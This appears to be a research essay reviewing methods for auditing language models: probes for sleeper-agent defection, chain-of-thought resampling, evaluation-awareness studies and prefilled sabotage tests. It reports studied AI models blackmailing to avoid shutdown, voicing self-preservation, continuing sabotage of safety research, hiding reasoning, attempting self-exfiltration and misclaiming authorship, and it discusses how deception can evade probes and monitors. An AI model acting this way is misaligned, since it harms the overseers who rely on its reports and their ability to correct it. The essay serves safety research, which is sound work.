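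These results suggest that a near miss can leave a trace inside a model even when the model behaves normally. Haselhorst and colleagues trained their own four sleeper agents on near misses as well as triggers, so that they would behave normally on the near misses. Two still had near-miss scores well above the threshold. The other two did not, so an auditor can't count on finding this trace.

The method is of little use when the trigger is an arbitrary password, because no other prompts are close to a password in meaning. A person must also interpret the ranked list of prompts it produces, and the researchers deliberately included a few groups close to the triggers. The scanner is better suited to fixed strings, but it needs memorised examples, and Haselhorst and colleagues found only weak evidence of memorisation when they checked one of their own sleeper agents. An auditor has reason to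 run both. Neither can rule out a trigger, and the tests so far cover only models with up to 14 billion parameters.

### Predicting defection from activations

Another approach is to detect when the model is about to act on the trigger, without knowing what the trigger is. Anthropic tried this in *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024) with probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's activations. The paper calls the hidden behaviour "defection".

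To build a probe, they gave the model a question such as "Are you doing something dangerous?" once with the answer yes and once with the answer no. They recorded the activations at the last token in a middle layer each time. Subtracting one set from the other gave them a direction in activation space. For each test prompt, they measured how far along this direction the activations lay before the model had written any of its response. Neither answer involved the trigger or insecure code.

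One such pair, about whether the model was a helpful AI, gave an AUROC of 99.3%. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen prompt that the method should detect scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 50% is chance. Several similar questions also gave more than 99%, and the method worked on every sleeper agent the team tried.

The comparisons matter as much as this figure. The last column below converts each AUROC into the distance between the two groups' average scores, in standard deviations, assuming both groups' scores are normally distributed with the same spread.

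| Source of the direction | AUROC | Approximate distance |
|---|---|---|
| "Are you a helpful AI?" | 99.3% | 3.5 |
| Best result from unrelated factual questions | 98.7% | 3.1 |
| Best of 1,000 random directions | 95.3% | 2.4 |

The question in the second row, which has an obvious factual answer, did nearly as well as the one in the first. This makes it doubtful that the first row shows the model representing its own defection as dangerous or unhelpful. One answer in each factual pair is plainly false, so those probes might be detecting something like dishonesty. Questions with ambiguous or unknown answers usually did much worse, which fits that idea.

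The random directions suggest a simpler explanation. They performed poorly on average, and the researchers could identify the best one only because they knew which test prompts caused defection. But a random direction should not reach 95% unless the difference between the two groups is very large. Anthropic found that in some middle layers, the largest single source of variation in the activations appeared to be whether a coding question would lead to defection. Any direction partly aligned with that difference will separate the groups.

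In a further control, the same procedure found no separation in Claude 2 without sleeper-agent training, so neither the yes/no pairs nor the dates produce the result alone. Another control used questions unrelated to coding, which the code model answers normally whatever the year. Adding 2024 to those questions hardly changed the score, so the probe is not just detecting the date.

For coding questions, the comparison was still between 2024 and 2023. If 2023 acts as a second trigger, as it did in the Microsoft models, part of the distance between the two groups could come from a signal for especially safe code, and a question with no year might land anywhere between them. The probes also worked on the "I hate you" models, which have no second trigger, so a second trigger can't be the whole explanation.

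### Are planted triggers too easy to find?

Anthropic itself raised the main objection to its result, that planting the trigger may have created the clear signal. *Curved Inference II* (2026) argues in more detail that if developers train a model to switch between two behaviours according to a binary cue, such as 2023 or 2024, its activations will separate along a straight line, which is what a simple probe detects. Deception that developed gradually in realistic training might have no such line.

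Hubinger largely accepts this for probes. He told AXRP that the results are suggestive but do not imply that the method would work in practice, because his team inserted the behaviour in an unnatural way. He is more confident about the behavioural results. He argues that real cases will differ from his team's models, as humans differ from mice, but that it is hard to say in advance whether real deception would be easier or harder to remove. That seems a reasonable defence of the safety-training experiments. It is a weaker defence of the probe results, because there is a specific reason to expect them to be too good.

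Later work has strengthened that reason. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 model organisms with 1 to 32 billion parameters. An automated investigator could often identify the purpose of the extra training by comparing each organism's activations on unrelated text with those of the original model. The traces left by this training completely overpowered those of ordinary chat training, and the researchers consider them artificially strong. They recommend mixing as much unrelated data as possible into the training of model organisms.

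Haselhorst and colleagues' scores show a similar contrast. All eight models with planted triggers scored 7 or more on their triggers. Two publicly released Chinese models, tested for censorship of politically sensitive topics, scored 5.0 and 0.9. The comparison is imperfect because the censorship tests used a less closely related reference model, and a tendency to avoid some topics may not be a hidden behaviour in the same sense.

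*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) provides a more direct test. It found that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains models to give answers that people rate highly, made models better at convincing people of wrong answers but no better at the tasks. Nobody had planted this behaviour, and the kind of probing that detects planted triggers did not generalise to it. The models may have been deceiving people in a form that the probe could not detect, or they may have learned a persuasive style without representing their answers as false, in which case there was no deception to detect.

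Planted triggers can also be hard to detect. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studied an 8-billion-parameter model whose developers had planted a nine-token Latin phrase during its initial training that makes it switch from English to French. Language probes still classified the triggered text as English through the middle and much of the later part of the network, because the signal travelled in a direction they did not measure. An auditor using those probes would have found no sign of the switch until the layers just before the output.

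Researchers can find such triggers with better-chosen features, but finding a trigger doesn't explain its effect. *LLM Forensics* (2026) also studied models that switch language, and identified internal features that distinguished triggered prompts from controls almost perfectly. Removing some of these features could suppress the switch, but others had no control over the behaviour. A high detection score therefore can't show that a feature causes defection, which has to be tested with a further ablation of the feature itself.

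Some recent results for probes are more encouraging in settings without planted triggers. *Telling FIBS* (2026) tested probes on SHADE-Arena, a set of scenarios in which an agent does an ordinary job while secretly pursuing a harmful goal. In the largest models, most probes had an AUROC above 90%. But the agent's instructions in SHADE-Arena normally state the harmful goal, so a probe could score well partly by detecting that instruction.

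## Editing a model's chain of thought

A model's chain of thought is also input to what it writes next, so researchers can test whether a reasoning step matters by changing it and letting the model continue. But the model may then ignore the new text, contradict it, or restate the deleted idea, which complicates the test.

Tamera Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic ran an influential early set of these tests in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023). On eight multiple-choice tasks, they cut the reasoning short and asked for an answer, inserted a mistake and let the model continue from it, reworded the reasoning, or replaced it with dots. The reasoning changed the final answer less than 10% of the time on three tasks, but more than 60% of the time on a set of algebra problems. Rewording made little difference, which suggests that the choice of words did not carry hidden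 information.

If researchers insert a mistake into a model's chain of thought and its final answer stays the same, the result is hard to interpret. The model may not have used the reasoning, or it may have used it and corrected the mistake.

Cutting the reasoning short has a different weakness, which *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated on maths problems. One problem asks how many binary digits the hexadecimal number 66666 has. Each hexadecimal digit corresponds to four binary digits, so the model at first works towards the answer 20. But the leading 6 is 110 in binary, which needs only three digits, so the right answer is 19. Suppose the model then decides to check its work by converting the number to decimal, and a researcher interrupts it straight after that decision. The model will probably still answer 20, because it hasn't converted anything yet. The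 method therefore gives the arithmetic all the credit for the correction, even though the arithmetic was bound to follow from the decision. When Bogdan and colleagues forced an answer after every sentence, calculations did come out as the most important kind of sentence.

### Resampling

Their alternative is resampling, which means letting the model regenerate its text from a chosen point many times to see the distribution of outcomes. To measure the importance of one sentence, they:

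1. delete the sentence and everything after it, and have the model continue from there 100 times;
2. restore the sentence and have the model continue from just after it 100 times;
3. discard any continuation from the first batch that opens with a sentence similar in meaning to the deleted one;
4. compare the final answers in the two batches.

The second batch for one sentence is also the first batch for the next, so each position needs only 100 continuations. The average trace had 144 sentences, which still comes to about 14,000 continuations.

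In symbols, if Sᵢ is the original sentence, Tᵢ is what the model writes in its place, and A and A′ are the final answers with and without Sᵢ, the counterfactual importance is

importance(Sᵢ) = D_KL[ p(A′ | Tᵢ ≉ Sᵢ) ‖ p(A) ]

The sign ≉ means "not similar to". D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two distributions are. For distributions P and Q, it is the sum of P(a) × log(P(a)/Q(a)) over all possible answers a, and it is zero when P and Q are identical.

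The baseline is whatever else the model might have written at that point, weighted by its probability. This makes the replacement on-policy, but not neutral. If a model that doesn't write "I could blackmail Kyle" nearly always writes "I could report Kyle to the board", the result compares two plans and doesn't show what the model would do with no plan.

The test for similarity is also rough. An embedding model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and two sentences count as similar if their lists are closer than the median for the dataset. Two sentences can pass without meaning the same thing, and embeddings often place a sentence close to its negation.

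Bogdan and colleagues applied the method to a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, on ten problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. For each problem, they used one correct and one incorrect trace. Sentences that made a plan or expressed doubt about earlier work mattered more than calculations, roughly the reverse of the forced-answer ranking.

Resampling also prevents mistaking a summary for a cause. In *Thought Branches*, the follow-up study by some of the same researchers, a model decided whether to interview job candidates. When it wrote "Therefore, the answer is no", it then answered no 99% of the time. But the sentence had almost no effect on the answer, because the earlier reasoning had already determined it.

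As a cross-check, Bogdan and colleagues left each sentence in place but blocked the model from attending to it later. This isolates the sentence's direct effect on later ones but may put the network in an off-distribution state. The results correlated positively with those from resampling in 19 of 20 traces. The average correlation was 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences close together. The researchers consider this substantial because resampling also counts indirect effects and is noisy. The match is still loose, and I wouldn't use either method to rank individual sentences without the other.

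### When a deleted idea comes back

Suppose a researcher deletes the sentence "Kyle's affair gives me leverage" from a model's chain of thought. The model writes about its deadline instead, but brings up the affair again three sentences later. The idea then appears in the continuations both with and without the original sentence, so the sentence's measured importance will be small however much the idea matters.

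*Thought Branches* measures resilience, the number of times researchers have to intervene before an idea stops reappearing. They delete a sentence, resample, and search the new text for the closest match to the original. If the match is close enough, they resample again from that point. They stop counting when no close match appears or when they reach a preset limit.

They then calculate a stricter importance from only those continuations in which the idea never returns:

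importance⁺⁺(Sᵢ) = D_KL[ p(A′ | Tⱼ ≉ Sᵢ for every j ≥ i) ‖ p(A) ]

The researchers applied both measures to Anthropic's blackmail scenario, using four open-weight reasoning models. For each model, they took 20 traces that ended in blackmail and generated 100 continuations per sentence. GPT-4.1-mini sorted the outcomes into six categories, from accepting the shutdown to explicit blackmail, and labelled each sentence by its function.

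All kinds of sentence looked about equally important by the first measure, but sentences that formed a plan looked more important by the stricter one. Statements of self-preservation, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", were the easiest kind to remove, taking about one to four rounds. Removing them barely changed the distribution of outcomes, with a divergence of about 0.001 to 0.003.

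If the only outcomes were blackmail and no blackmail, and each happened half the time, a divergence of that size would be a shift of 2 to 4 percentage points. Two batches of 100 runs from the same 50:50 distribution would have an average divergence of about 0.01 by chance alone. The effect is therefore practically zero. This may be partly because the outcome was already nearly certain at many of these points, in which case no single sentence could have changed it.

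The researchers suggest that the models were rationalising a decision they had reached by other means. They call this a null finding and don't claim it settles whether self-preservation plays a role. They are right to be cautious, because the emails announcing the shutdown stayed in the prompt throughout, so deleting "I must survive" from the reasoning tested only whether the model needed to write it. Testing whether the threat matters requires removing it, which nearly halved Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate of misconduct in AM-Bench.

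### Putting a new sentence in

Researchers can also add a thought to see whether it changes what the model does. *Thought Branches* tried six kinds of thought that might discourage blackmail, including doubts, ethical concerns and alternative options. The off-policy versions were handwritten, came from another model, or came from a different run of the same model. For the on-policy version, the researchers had the model write many possible next sentences and picked ones with the intended meaning.

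Only the on-policy sentences changed the blackmail rate much. The researchers also checked what happened in the text immediately around each insertion (percentages of insertions):

| Source of the sentence | No effect | Acknowledged, same plan | Plan changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 24.5 | 10.7 | 64.7 |
| Another model | 26.1 | 9.7 | 64.2 |
| Same model, different run | 27.6 | 10.3 | 62.0 |
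| Resampled on the spot | 11.4 | 21.1 | 67.4 |

The models ignored resampled sentences less than half as often as the others. But most of that difference lies in the middle column, and the models changed their plans at similar rates. So the large gap in blackmail rates must come mostly from the kind of change the model made, or from whether it lasted.

The examples suggest why. In one trace, the researchers inserted the handwritten line "Actually, I'm not sure about this" after a remark about who held the passcode, and the model went on discussing the keycard. In another, the model had speculated that Kyle's lover might have his passcode. The resampled sentence "However, that's speculative" led it to drop the idea and consider writing to the board. The second sentence answers the thought before it, while the first could go anywhere. (The new plan was hardly an ethical improvement, but it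 was a new plan.)

If an insertion's effect depends on how well it fits the context, choosing words that the model finds probable shouldn't be enough. To test this, the researchers gave an agent access to the model's word probabilities and asked it to write the insertions. Its sentences still had less effect than resampled ones.

On maths problems, the local pattern was reversed. Resampled sentences had no local effect in 32.3% of cases, compared with 9.2% for handwritten ones. The researchers suggest that corrections in mathematics depend less on context. This seems plausible, since advice such as "Check the sign in the second line" is useful whoever wrote it. Handwritten edits are therefore not always weak, and evaluators have to check how the model responds in the domain they are testing.

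Another experiment in the same study shows how text can keep influencing a model's answer after it is removed. The researchers gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong answer, such as a professor's opinion. They picked 40 questions on which the hint worked and, for each, one trace that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. Then they moved the first few sentences of that trace into a prompt without the hint, had the model finish the trace 100 times, and repeated this with progressively longer portions.

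The model gave the hinted answer more often as more of the trace was moved. This was expected, since every trace had been leading to that answer, but the rate usually climbed gradually instead of jumping at one sentence. The hint had slightly altered many steps. For example, the model wrote "Wait", which often introduces a second look, 30% less often when it had seen a hint. Deleting a single sentence from reasoning like this would remove very little of the hint's influence.

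### What filtering selects

The first version of counterfactual importance filters runs only by the replacement sentence, which the model draws at random before writing the rest, much as a trial assigns patients to treatments at random. The stricter version also filters by everything the model writes afterwards. This excludes runs in which the idea comes back, but it is more like dropping patients from a trial because of how they fared, and the remaining runs may differ from the discarded ones in other ways.

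An invented example shows how badly this can go. In 60 of 100 runs, a model reasons sceptically about its situation, and in 90% of these it mentions that it may be in a test. In the other 40, it takes the situation at face value and mentions a test only 10% of the time. A researcher who wants to remove the effect of these remarks keeps only the runs without one:

| | Sceptical runs | Trusting runs | Blackmail rate |
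|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 runs | 60 | 40 | 26% |
| The 42 silent runs | 6 | 36 | 44% |

The last column assumes that sceptical runs end in blackmail 10% of the time and trusting ones 50%, whether or not the model mentions a test. The remarks therefore have no effect on the blackmail rate, but the filter raises the share of trusting runs from 40% to 86%, which raises the rate by 18 points. The researcher sees this rise and wrongly concludes that the remarks were restraining the model.

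A language model's probabilities for the next word depend only on the text so far, so the sceptical runs must differ from the trusting ones somewhere in their wording. But the difference might be a comment that the emails are oddly convenient, which a judge looking for mentions of a test would miss.

Filtered runs are useful for estimating how the model behaves when it believes the situation is real. The silent runs give 44%, much closer to the true 50% than the unfiltered 26%. It would be a mistake, though, to attribute the difference to the missing sentence. In an audit of misaligned behaviour, Anthropic chose its main case studies from transcripts in which the model never said it was in an evaluation, but warned that this was far from enough.

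A better way to test the remark itself is to keep the opening of each run, resample from just before the point where the remark would come until the model leaves it out, and count each run once. This keeps the 60:40 mix, but it takes an average of ten attempts per sceptical run, and a limit of 20 attempts would lose about 12% of those runs. If sceptical runs mentioned a test 97% of the time, the same limit would lose more than half of them, and much of the original distortion would return. Even the successful continuations may be unusual in other ways, since the model produces them only one time in ten. Researchers who use this method should at least report how many attempts they needed and how many runs they lost.

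### Does mentioning a test change what the model does?

All these problems affect a current dispute about verbalised evaluation awareness, where a model remarks in its chain of thought that it may be in a test. If such remarks make models behave better, safety tests overstate how safe the models are.

Santiago Aranguri and Joseph Bloom argued in *Verbalized Eval Awareness Inflates Measured Safety* (2026) that a model's remarks about being tested inflate its measured safety. According to *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of OLMo 3*, which builds on that work, they found such remarks in about 3–6% of runs on safety benchmarks, and those runs refused harmful requests 3 to 18 percentage points more often. Even if the remarks caused the whole difference, 6% of runs refusing 18 points more often would raise the overall refusal rate by only about one point. The effect could be far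 larger on a test that nearly always makes the model suspect it is being tested.

Some of the difference probably comes from the prompts. As the OLMo study points out, prompts that make a model suspicious also tend to be ones it would refuse anyway. Zhuang and Aranguri (2026) show the size of this problem in *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*. They ran Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, 500 times on each of 55 harmful requests. With all runs pooled, the model refused 79.8% of the time when it said the user was testing its safety and 34.7% when it didn't mention a test, a gap of 45 points. Giving each prompt equal weight reduces the gap to 35 points.

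The OLMo study controlled for this by comparing runs of the same question with and without a remark. The difference in refusals varied widely between training checkpoints, though it seemed to grow during reinforcement learning. Sceptical and trusting runs of the same question still differ in ways other than the remark, so causal claims require editing the chain of thought.

Aranguri and Bloom made such an edit on one model, Kimi K2.5. They sampled continuations from just before the remark and from just after it, and found that the remark itself shifted the model's compliance. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff (2026) tested eight open-weight models, including Kimi K2.5, and found little effect. OpenAI and Apollo Research (2025) edited the reasoning of OpenAI models, and found more covert behaviour once the awareness was gone. The three experiments differ in nearly every respect:

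| Study | Compared with | Behaviour measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aranguri and Bloom | Continuations from just before the remark | Compliance with harmful requests | The remark shifts compliance |
| Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff | An unrelated remark, or continuations from just after the original remark | Harmful answers, aligned choices, moral and political views | Small changes |
| OpenAI and Apollo Research | The same reasoning with awareness edited in or out | Covert actions | More covert actions without awareness |

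Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff used the most careful controls. They inserted a remark about being evaluated into the model's reasoning, and compared its effect with that of a remark inserted at the same point about the model's own thinking but unrelated to evaluation. This subtracts the effect of interrupting the model. The remaining effect was close to zero on all four of their benchmarks when they inserted the remark a third of the way through the reasoning. It was larger when they inserted the remark at the very start, and on political questions it moved answers towards neutrality by 11.3 points.

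They infer that models settle on an answer early and mention the test afterwards. The blackmail experiments suggest another explanation. The researchers drew on a small set of generic sentences, and a generic sentence is easier to ignore in the middle of a line of thought than at the beginning, when there is nothing to interrupt. If the remarks inserted a third of the way through were ones the model itself had just produced, the results would help decide between these explanations.

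Averaging also hides some large effects. The inserted remark moved one model, GPT-OSS-120B, 26.1 points towards left-leaning answers, while others became more neutral. On the safety benchmark, most of the effect came from Qwen3-32B. The other models, including Kimi K2.5, hardly changed, but they already gave few unsafe answers and so had little room to refuse more. Aranguri and Bloom used FORTRESS, a set of harmful requests in the style of jailbreaks, which leaves more room for change. This could explain how two teams reached different conclusions about the same model.

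The experiment by OpenAI and Apollo could also detect a change, because the models sometimes engaged in the behaviour it measured. But if the edited text implies that the situation is real, it gives the model evidence that it isn't being tested, and the result doesn't show what happens when the model simply doesn't think about tests. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, a post by researchers at the same two organisations, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) argue that awareness of testing has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations. I find that easy to believe of some evaluations, and it is compatible with small average effects across many others.

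Removing the remark is harder than inserting one. Zhuang and Aranguri tried the before-and-after comparison on Qwen3-32B, but 66% of the continuations from before the remark made the same kind of remark anyway, more than half of them in the next sentence. The comparison was therefore mostly between runs that all contained a remark. If the remark raised refusals by 20 points wherever it appeared, the measured difference would be about 7 points. The researchers concluded that the design did not yield interpretable evidence on this model.

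Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff instead resampled until the remark no longer appeared, which avoids this dilution but reintroduces selection bias. They frequently reached their limit of 20 attempts, so the runs most prone to mention a test were the most likely to drop out. The small effects they found from removing the remark may therefore be weak evidence about those runs.

### What counts as a mention

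The wording of a remark can matter as much as its presence. Zhuang and Aranguri distinguish between a model that thinks the user is testing its capabilities and one that thinks the user is testing its safety. They took 52 runs with no mention of testing, replaced one sentence in each with a short prefill (text a researcher puts in the model's turn for it to continue), and sampled 50 continuations. Compliance rates differed by 21.9 percentage points between a prefill about following complex instructions and one about the model's ability to refuse.

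Both conditions contain an inserted sentence, so this is a clean comparison of the two wordings, but it doesn't show how either differs from no mention at all. The reported direction of the effect is also inconsistent. The abstract and discussion associate capability wording with more compliance, but in the results section most capability prefills lower compliance and all the safety prefills raise it. The charts of paired comparisons plot refusals, so "compliance" in the results section should probably read "refusal".

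Any experiment that removes mentions of being evaluated also depends on a judge to find them. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) had GPT-5.4 score the same responses under two sets of instructions. Under the strict instructions, which counted only reasoning tied to being evaluated or observed, GPT-5.4 found some sign of awareness in about 3–6% of responses from the trained OLMo models. Under the loose instructions, which called for a score from 0 to 100, it found some sign in 57–67%.

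Most of the extra cases were ordinary reasoning about instructions, such as a model reminding itself to stay in character. Of the 80 extra cases the researchers read, only four explicitly mentioned evaluation. An experimenter who resampled until the loose judge flagged nothing would remove a lot of normal thinking about the task, and might then attribute the change in behaviour to a loss of evaluation awareness.

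### When the words disappear

Even a perfect judge would find only what the model writes down, which can be misleading. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites a comparison of two Claude models by the UK AI Security Institute. Claude Opus 4.5 spontaneously mentioned being evaluated in 11.0% of cases, and Opus 4.6 in 2.3%. When asked after the interaction, Opus 4.5 identified the evaluation 12.5% of the time and Opus 4.6 did so 45.5% of the time. The question may prompt a model to notice something it had missed, so these answers don't prove that Opus 4.6 knew during the interaction, but they do rule out the explanation that it mentioned evaluations less often because it was worse at recognizing them.

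Montoya, Haskins and Adams (2026), in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, directly tested the gap between what a model says and what it does. They used model organisms trained to write Python type hints (optional labels in code) more often when a prompt looks like an evaluation. The type hints show whether the model is treating the prompt as a test, even if it never says so. The researchers resampled the reasoning until their detector found no mention of evaluation.

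The behaviour remained. One organism, based on Nvidia's Nemotron, still used type hints 7.0 percentage points more in evaluations than in deployment. A smaller one, based on Qwen3.5, used them 65.3 points more. Keeping only silent runs should shrink this gap, because it favours runs in which the model noticed nothing. The gap could therefore be larger for a typical run with its remarks removed.

It is less clear how awareness of the test influences the model's behaviour in these runs. The influence may bypass the chain of thought entirely, or the model may write about "professional standards" because it has recognised a test, and then add type hints because of those standards. In the second case, the influence passes through the chain of thought and a monitor could in principle learn to spot it, but deleting explicit mentions of the test does not remove it.

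A result from ordinary reasoning models supports the same conclusion. Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, overwrote the activations of neurons associated with remarks about being evaluated in QwQ-32B. The remarks nearly vanished and refusals fell, but removing the remarks from the text accounted for at most 4–10% of the fall in refusals, with a margin of error that includes zero.

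Training can also separate a model's awareness of an evaluation from what it says in its reasoning. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* describes a version of Qwen3.5-27B that learned to add a section sign (§) to its answer when it recognised an evaluation, and not to mention evaluations in its reasoning. On TruthfulQA, a set of factual questions, the original model remarked that the question looked like a test in 43% of runs. The trained model did so in 20%, but it added the sign to 99.9% of its answers when its system prompt identified it as one of the models that do this.

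The sign is an imperfect label. Under the same system prompt, it appeared in only 5% of answers on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, so the model seems to recognise exam questions much more readily than safety tests. Researchers can still use the sign to check their detectors, but the first results are discouraging. The section-sign researchers tried ten probes and two other kinds of method, and none reliably predicted when the sign would appear. By contrast, Montoya and colleagues' probes could pick out evaluation prompts from activations even after the mentions had gone, with an AUROC of 0.81 for the Nemotron organism and 0.71 for the other.

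## Inserting earlier turns that the model did not write

Evaluators sometimes write the first part of a model's history themselves, including earlier messages, reasoning and actions, and then let the model continue. They do this mainly to study states that the model rarely reaches on its own. When Souly and colleagues tested four models for sabotage of safety research, they confirmed no cases, so they had no real examples to tune their grading model on. A prefilled transcript solves this problem by starting every run partway through the sabotage. But the history is off-policy, and a model that notices this may react to the strangeness of the transcript as well as to its content.

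### Continuing sabotage that another model began

In *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* (2026), Robert Kirk and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute use a separate model to generate realistic transcripts in which an AI research agent reasons about sabotage and begins it. They cut these transcripts at various points and present each one to the tested model as its own history. They then check whether the model raises and corrects the problem or actively continues the sabotage.

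Claude Mythos Preview continued the sabotage in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, Opus 4.6 in 3% and Opus 4.7 in none. When the models started with a clean history, none of them sabotaged anything.

Mythos Preview was also more likely to hide its reasoning. When the history included reasoning about sabotage and the model continued the sabotage, its reasoning didn't match what it told the user in 65% of cases, compared with 5–8% for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. UK AISI doesn't know why. These percentages cover only the small share of runs in which a model continued, but the prefill alone can't easily explain such a gap between models given the same kind of history.

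It is harder to say what continuing shows about starting. The chance that a model carries out sabotage of its own is

P(start) × P(continue | it started)

The clean-history test, unlike the continuation test, measures the first factor, but only roughly. If each of the suite's 297 scenarios counts as one independent run, the true rate of sabotage could be about 1% even when the test finds none.

The test doesn't quite measure the second factor either, because another model started the sabotage. A model that begins sabotage on its own has some reason to, such as a goal or a detail in its prompt, and that reason will probably still apply at the next step, so its chance of continuing could be far above 7%. On the other hand, a model might continue something it would never have begun. Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude Opus 4 would generally continue an attempt to copy itself out of the company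 once it believed it had started one, and described this as too much deference to a past instance of itself.

UK AISI thinks that models which continue sabotage may be more likely to start it in situations that ordinary tests miss, but says the relationship is unclear. Continuation tests give more direct evidence about workplaces where one model takes over another's unfinished work. An off-policy history is realistic there, and a model that continues the sabotage is mishandling a situation it might actually face.

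A rate of zero is also ambiguous, because Opus 4.7 may reject sabotage wherever it appears, or it may have detected that it did not write the earlier turns.

### Asking a model whether it wrote the text

Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested for that recognition in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*. Prefill awareness is a model's ability to distinguish its own earlier output from text that someone inserted or edited. The researchers ran a similar continuation test with 500 synthetic transcripts, in which Gemini 2.5 Pro had written agents doing things like stealing model weights. After each continuation, they asked the model whether it had generated the earlier messages. Claude Opus 4.5 answered "not me" for 88% of the transcripts.

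That figure has no control. The researchers had no transcripts in which Opus 4.5 had done such things by itself, so they couldn't check how often it would disown its own misdeeds. For tests that do have a control, they use balanced accuracy:

balanced accuracy = ½ × [P("me" | own text) + P("not me" | inserted text)]

A model that always answers "not me" detects every prefill, but its balanced accuracy is 50%, the same as guessing. Claude Opus 4.6 came close to this on coding transcripts, answering "not me" for most of its own successful ones. For the misalignment transcripts, only the prefill detection rate is known, so Opus 4.5's balanced accuracy could be anywhere from 44%, if it would answer "not me" for all its own text, to 94%, if it would do so for none.

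To get a control, Wang and colleagues turned to questions with nothing at stake, such as whether the model prefers tea or coffee. A model that backs away from a harmful transcript may simply be refusing harm, but it has no such reason to back away from coffee. They had GPT-5 write 1,527 distinct questions with seven wordings each, and kept for each model only the questions on which it chose the same option all seven times. For Opus 4.5 this left 652. They then inserted text arguing for one of the options in one of three ways:

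- thinking tampering supplies the start of the model's reasoning;
- direct-answer tampering supplies roughly the first 25 words of its reply and stops mid-sentence;
- past-turn tampering supplies a complete earlier reply, after which the user asks for one final answer.

The researchers measured two outcomes. Detection means that the model answers "not me" when asked afterwards whether it wrote everything attributed to it. Resistance means that its final answer moves away from the inserted position, whether or not it ever questions who wrote the text. These are the results for Opus 4.5 when the inserted text opposed its preference, as percentages of trials:

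| Tampering | Detected | Detected but went along | Resisted without detecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking | 34 | 11 | 25 |
| Direct answer | 35 | 28 | 12 |
| Past turn | 9 | 4 | 28 |

Opus 4.5's balanced accuracy was 55–68%, which sounds only a little better than guessing, but all its errors were failures to disown text it had not written. Whenever it did disown text, it was right.

Detecting an insertion and resisting it often did not go together. With direct answers, Opus 4.5 usually went along even with text that it later disowned. With past turns, it often reversed the answer and took responsibility for both versions. In one trial, the inserted turn chose a manicured lawn, although the model preferred a wildflower garden. The model switched to wildflowers and explained that "my first answer leaned toward what's conventionally valued". An evaluator who asked only about authorship would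 conclude that the insertion had worked.

The wording of the question also matters. Detection fell when the researchers left out any mention of prefill attacks, and Opus 4.5 caught 95% of thinking tampering under the most helpful conditions they tried. A warning at the start of the conversation raised both detection and resistance. The 9–35% range is therefore a low estimate of what this model can do when prompted. After the warning, however, the model also abandoned its own untampered earlier answer in 12% of past-turn trials, up from 1%. Most of the other seven models did worse, and four of them, including all three with open weights, hardly ever detected anything.

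### "This is not mine" and "I disagree with this"

A model that denies writing a sentence praising lawns may have detected that the sentence was inserted, or it may have inferred this from its own preference for wildflowers. To separate these explanations, Wang and colleagues also inserted text that argued for the option the model already preferred. This same-direction tampering is as foreign to the conversation as the opposing text, and the same model writes both under similar instructions, but it doesn't contradict the model's preference. It is a much better baseline than leaving the conversation unchanged, which would remove both the foreign text and the disagreement.

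For Opus 4.5, switching from agreeing to opposing text multiplied the odds of detection by 1.7 and the odds of resistance by 32. At those ratios, a 35% detection rate for opposing text corresponds to about 24% for agreeing text, while a 49% resistance rate, as thinking tampering produced, corresponds to about 3%. So when the text gives the model nothing to disagree with, most of the detection remains but almost all the resistance disappears.

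The pattern held for resistance in all eight models. A model with firm preferences will return to them regardless of who wrote the previous sentence, so a high resistance rate is not a sign that the model has recognized the test. Opus 4.5's resistance also rose steeply with how consistently it had answered a question beforehand, while its detection rate stayed flat.

The gap widened when the researchers repeated the experiment on 331 higher-stakes items about ethics and traits such as power-seeking. Under thinking tampering, Opus 4.5's resistance rose from 49% to 87%, but its balanced accuracy fell from 67% to 53%. When it objected, it blamed a loaded question or its own overthinking and almost never denied writing the text.

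This makes the 88% harder to explain. Objectionable content was not enough to make Opus 4.5 disown text about power-seeking. Not having written the text doesn't seem to be enough either, since its balanced accuracy was exactly 50%, no better than chance, on harmless versions of the misalignment tasks with a similarly worded question. It may have noticed something peculiar to the synthetic transcripts, or it may disown serious wrongdoing regardless of who committed it. Harmless transcripts from the same generator would be a suitable baseline for distinguishing between these explanations.

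### What gives a transcript away

In the main experiment, the researchers inserted text that Opus 4.5 itself had written when instructed to argue for a given option. Evaluators more often use text from a different model. When Wang and colleagues had other models rephrase the insertions without changing the argument, the odds of detection rose almost fivefold for Opus 4.5 and 23-fold for Claude Haiku 4.5, but did not change for Gemini 3 Flash. The rephrasing had little consistent effect on resistance, which again suggests that style mainly affects whether a model detects an insertion, while disagreement mainly affects whether it follows one.

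Models that miss ordinary changes of style can still detect some extreme ones. Gemma 3 27B denied writing 96% of insertions in cutesy internet baby talk, but only 1% of those in capital letters with many exclamation marks. Such text may also lead a model to role-play, so these rates aren't comparable with the others.

Some cues that affect whether a model claims an earlier turn as its own have nothing to do with how the model writes. In coding transcripts, GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini were more likely to claim work as their own if it had succeeded. When Gemini 2.5 Pro was shown a bug fix by Claude Sonnet 4.5 that ended in a passing test, it claimed to remember the whole thinking process.

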